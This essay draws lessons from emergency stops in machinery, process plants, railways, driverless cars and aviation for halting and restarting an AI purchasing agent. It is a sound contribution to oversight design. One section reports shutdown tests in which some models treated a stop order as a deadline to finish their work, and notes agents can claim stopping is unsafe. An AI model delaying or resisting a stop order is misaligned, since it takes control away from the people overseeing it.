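A machine can shut down in a set order without any discretion of its own, because its designers can fix the order beforehand. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for emergency stops, requires a design in which the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects", so the designers have to consider those effects. The stop must create no additional hazards and need no further intervention, which may call for a predetermined shutdown sequence. Some equipment may have to keep running, such as a magnet that holds metal in place.

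### Escalators, process plants and railways

Escalators have both a gradual and an abrupt stop. Perez cites a 1989 report on Washington's Metro, where a "glide stop" for ordinary halts brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). At a common escalator speed of half a metre a second, that takes about six seconds if the steps slow evenly. The emergency button acts immediately and can make riders fall. That risk is justified when the steps have caught someone's scarf, but not when a mechanic wants to inspect them.

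Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising the stop buttons because it feared pranks, but it put up prominent signs after a rider died when clothing caught in an escalator. Boston's authority ran a publicity campaign after the fatal accident in February 2026. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but one case isn't enough to tell.

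A process plant needs a more elaborate stop because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals under control. Cutting the power without regard to their state can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Plants therefore have automatic shutdown systems, in which sensors detect a dangerous condition and valves bring the plant to a defined safe state. In a common design, losing power or the control signal also moves the plant towards that state, so a broken cable does not disable the protection.

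A shutdown sequence protects people only if it starts. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators received high-pressure alarms but blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes. Methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, escaped and killed four workers. Attackers can also target the shutdown system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

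Perez also describes a useful division of authority in California's refineries, where any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. A company could give its warehouse clerk a similar right to recommend that the finance officer stop the purchasing agent.

A halted train is an obstacle to the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. If no further signal followed the explosion, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Today a crew can clip a wire across the rails, which makes the signalling system mark that section as occupied and turn the signals protecting it to danger. Similarly, when an agent is halted, every program and person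 waiting for its work should be notified, and they should not take its silence to mean that all is well.

Passenger alarms show why the person who orders a stop needs an immediate acknowledgement. On modern London Underground trains, pulling an alarm between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, so the driver can continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. At Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage, and about thirteen of them climbed onto the track after seeing little response. A finance officer who orders an agent to stop and sees no reaction may similarly cut its power, causing the damage that the shutdown she ordered was meant to prevent.

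A system also has to stay halted. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Too few hand brakes had been set to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people. Regulators responded with orders on how to secure unattended trains. An agent's pause can fail in a similar way if it depends on a program that another employee might restart without knowing why the program matters.

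### The minimum-risk state of a driverless vehicle

A driverless car that simply brakes may stop in a fast lane. The engineering body SAE International uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. This state may still be dangerous, since it is only the least risky one the car can reach.

The safe state depends on what still works. A car with a minor fault could drive to a car park or pull onto the hard shoulder. A car that has lost its cameras may be better off stopping in its lane with its hazard lights on than crossing two lanes it cannot see. If a driver is ready to take over, the system can hand over control, but a robotaxi without a driver has to reach a safe state by itself.

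A shutdown sequence can cause harm if the software misjudges the situation. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over often makes sense after a minor collision because it clears the road, but here staying still would have been much safer. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise later changed the software so that its cars would stay still after certain collisions. Designers therefore have to decide both what the shutdown sequence should be and when a system should skip it.

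### Halting the purchasing agent

An agent told to stop can abort immediately, finish its current step or undo what it has done. Feng and colleagues note that the value of a pause button depends on how the system handles actions already in progress. The right choice can differ for each action. Suppose the finance officer orders the purchasing agent to stop completely at 3 p.m.

| What the agent has left unfinished | What to do | Who must do it |
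|---|---|---|
| A payment waiting at the company's gateway | Cancel it, or complete it if it is properly due | The finance officer |
| A payment order that the bank has not yet accepted | Cancel it | The finance officer, through the bank's security procedure |
| A payment order with no reply from the bank | Find out whether the bank has it, then decide | The bookkeeper and the bank |
| A settled payment | Reverse it if the recipient agrees; otherwise seek compensation | The finance officer, then the company's lawyers |
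| A stock transfer entered for one warehouse but not the other | Complete it | A warehouse clerk or a simple program |
| A delivered email that ordered steel | Honour the order, or withdraw it and pay any compensation due | The purchasing manager, with legal advice |
| A task handed to the company's own helper agent | Cancel it, then deal with whatever the helper left unfinished | The company's IT staff |
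| A task handed to a partner's agent | Ask the partner to cancel it | The partner |

If the company assumes that the payment with no reply failed and sends the order again, it may pay twice. Tallam would have the system save an *idempotency token* before each outside action. This is a unique number that lets the recipient recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The bookkeeper can also use it to ask the bank what happened.

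For multi-step work, Tallam adopts the *saga pattern*, an established software technique that pairs each step with one that compensates for it. If the agent is halted after reserving steel, booking a lorry and paying a deposit, the company would recover the deposit, cancel the lorry and then release the steel. Working backwards avoids releasing the steel while the lorry is still on its way to collect it.

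Some actions, such as sending an email, have no such counterpart. Tallam proposes that companies classify each kind of action beforehand as fully, partly or not at all compensable, and that agents need explicit permission for actions that are not at all compensable. That would be sensible for emails that place orders.

Tallam also treats permission for an action as permission to compensate for it if the original condition no longer holds. This works for restoring a database entry but is too permissive for dealings with outsiders after a stop order. Cancelling the lorry may incur a fee, and the company may still want the steel, so a person should decide whether to cancel.

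The order of the steps matters too. If the IT staff end the orchestrating program first, they may lose its only list of helper agents. If they first revoke the bank credential and nobody else has one, the company may be unable to cancel tomorrow's payment. A safer sequence is:

1. Make the gateway refuse all new outside actions, and acknowledge the officer's order.
2. Save the list of helpers and unfinished actions, then stop the helpers.
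3. Cancel what can still be cancelled, starting with whatever takes effect soonest.
4. Revoke the agent's remaining credentials and end its program.

The officer needs her own bank credential for the third step. This sequence combines the two kinds of stop, because new actions through the gateway end at once and only the cleanup takes time.

### Who decides when the agent is ready to stop

An agent halfway through a stock transfer may report that it is not safe to stop yet, but an agent that puts its task ahead of the order could send the same report. In the shutdown tests described earlier, some models treated a stop order as a deadline for finishing their work. The agent can list its unfinished work, but it should not decide how much time it gets before it must stop.

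A deadline followed by a forced cut takes that decision away from the agent. In a category 1 stop, the ABB robot controller described in *Protective stop and emergency stop* uses the motors to bring the robot to rest and removes their power after about one second. For a software agent, a separate program should start a timer when the stop order arrives and revoke the agent's credentials when the time runs out. Only an authorised person should be able to extend the deadline.

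The right deadline depends on what the agent might do before it is cut off. Suppose one in twenty stop orders goes to an agent that keeps doing $20 of harm a second until the cutoff. Each extra second then costs $1 per order on average. Of the other agents, 90 per cent finish tidying up within 30 seconds and 99 per cent within 60, and an unfinished shutdown costs $500 to repair by hand.

Extending the deadline from 30 to 60 seconds costs $30 and saves about $43 (0.95 × 0.09 × $500), so it is worthwhile. Extending it to two minutes would cost another $60 and save less than $5. If the gateway has already blocked most harmful actions, each second of delay costs less and the company can afford a longer deadline.

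A forced cut can still interrupt a step partway through. For database changes, designers can make this harmless with a *transaction*, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, so the stock transfer would never be left half finished. Where cutting off the controls would itself be dangerous, as in a process plant, control should pass to a simpler system or a trained operator at the deadline.

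### What to preserve as evidence

Abruptly cutting a system's power can destroy the records that would explain why the stop was necessary. Perez warns that it may corrupt an agent's logs while leaving the agent's outside effects in place. The company should continuously copy the records to a place where the agent cannot change them. If it copies them every second, a forced cut loses at most about a second of records.

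For the purchasing agent, the company would need to keep:

- the officer's order, with the times at which she gave it and the gateway applied it
- the model's version, its instructions, its conversation history and any stored memory
- the agent's permissions, and those it passed to helpers
- each request it sent, the reply it received and the identifying number
- the gateway's log and the bank's statement, which the agent did not write

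The officer needs the list of requests immediately to find payments she can still cancel, and investigators will later need the instructions and history to work out why the agent acted as it did. Engineers should work on a copy of the agent, because restarting the original could overwrite its memory or set off a pending task.

Perez finds no AI law in force that specifies what must survive a halt in enough detail to establish that an agent has reached a safe state. The record-keeping duty in China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots comes closest.

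### When the system may restart

Resetting an agent's stop should allow a restart without causing one, as with an emergency stop button. Ending the halt also does not lift the ruling behind it. The company may restart its purchasing agent while the tribunal's freeze on the disputed invoice stays in force.

Aviation has the best-documented restart procedure. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 787. Airlines could fly it again only once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. In both this grounding and that of the 737 MAX, the aircraft's return depended on removing the risk. Perez points out that neither order set a return date or required an accident investigation to be completed first.

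This makes "find the cause first" too strict as a general rule. Boeing's changes to the 787 included a steel enclosure around the battery that vented smoke outside the aircraft and would help contain a fire whatever had started it. A company that does not know why its agent paid the wrong supplier could still restart the agent without the ability to make payments. To restore that ability, the company needs to know enough about the cause to tell whether the fix covers it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July 2026 before it understood the agents' message board, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

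The next step is to test the fix. The company can replay the saved events in a copy that cannot send real payments, and vary the invoices and instructions. If the agent passes 300 independent tests without a mistake, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate in similar cases is below 1 per cent. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass them all only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The result is weak evidence about cases unlike the tests.

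Someone must then have the authority to approve the restart. If the company ordered the halt itself, this could be the finance officer, advised by an engineer who did not write the fix. The purchasing manager should not approve it alone, because her department bears the cost of every further day without the agent. If a regulator or tribunal ordered the halt, that body must also agree to the restart.

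The agent should regain its powers in stages. It could first propose payments for a person to approve, then make small payments to established suppliers, and later resume its full work. At 20 payments a day, collecting 300 results at one stage would take 15 working days. Before the first stage, the company should rebuild the agent's task list from current records, because its saved list may contain payments that someone has already made by hand. Anthropic similarly restored Fable 5 in stages after adding a new classifier, though no law required the staging.

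Some defects can be fixed without a full halt. In 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars in the US through a software update that added driver warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. This avoids the risks of stopping and restarting, but it is reasonable only if the system is safe enough to run until the fix arrives.

### Proposals for AI systems

Machines, plants, trains and aircraft have established rules for halting and restarting, but most of the equivalent procedures for AI agents are still proposals. Perez finds no AI law in force that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. He proposes that an emergency order should state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they are met. He also wants everyone who would have to cooperate in a stop to agree on an interruption plan before the agent starts work.

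He also proposes delaying irreversible effects. The law could require that certain transfers be held before they settle, that deleted files stay recoverable for a time, or that some messages wait before release. A one-hour hold on the $49,000 payment would let the officer cancel it without the bank's or supplier's consent. The agent would only have to start an hour earlier to earn the discount. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

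For physical equipment, he proposes a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. If an agent let a connected oven overheat, a child could stop it. The control would not help with a harmful bank transfer, which nobody in the room can see.

Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water, when an AI system stops. Keeping staff trained for this costs money, and they may rarely need the skills. But trained staff, like an older model held in reserve, would make it easier to order a stop when one is needed.
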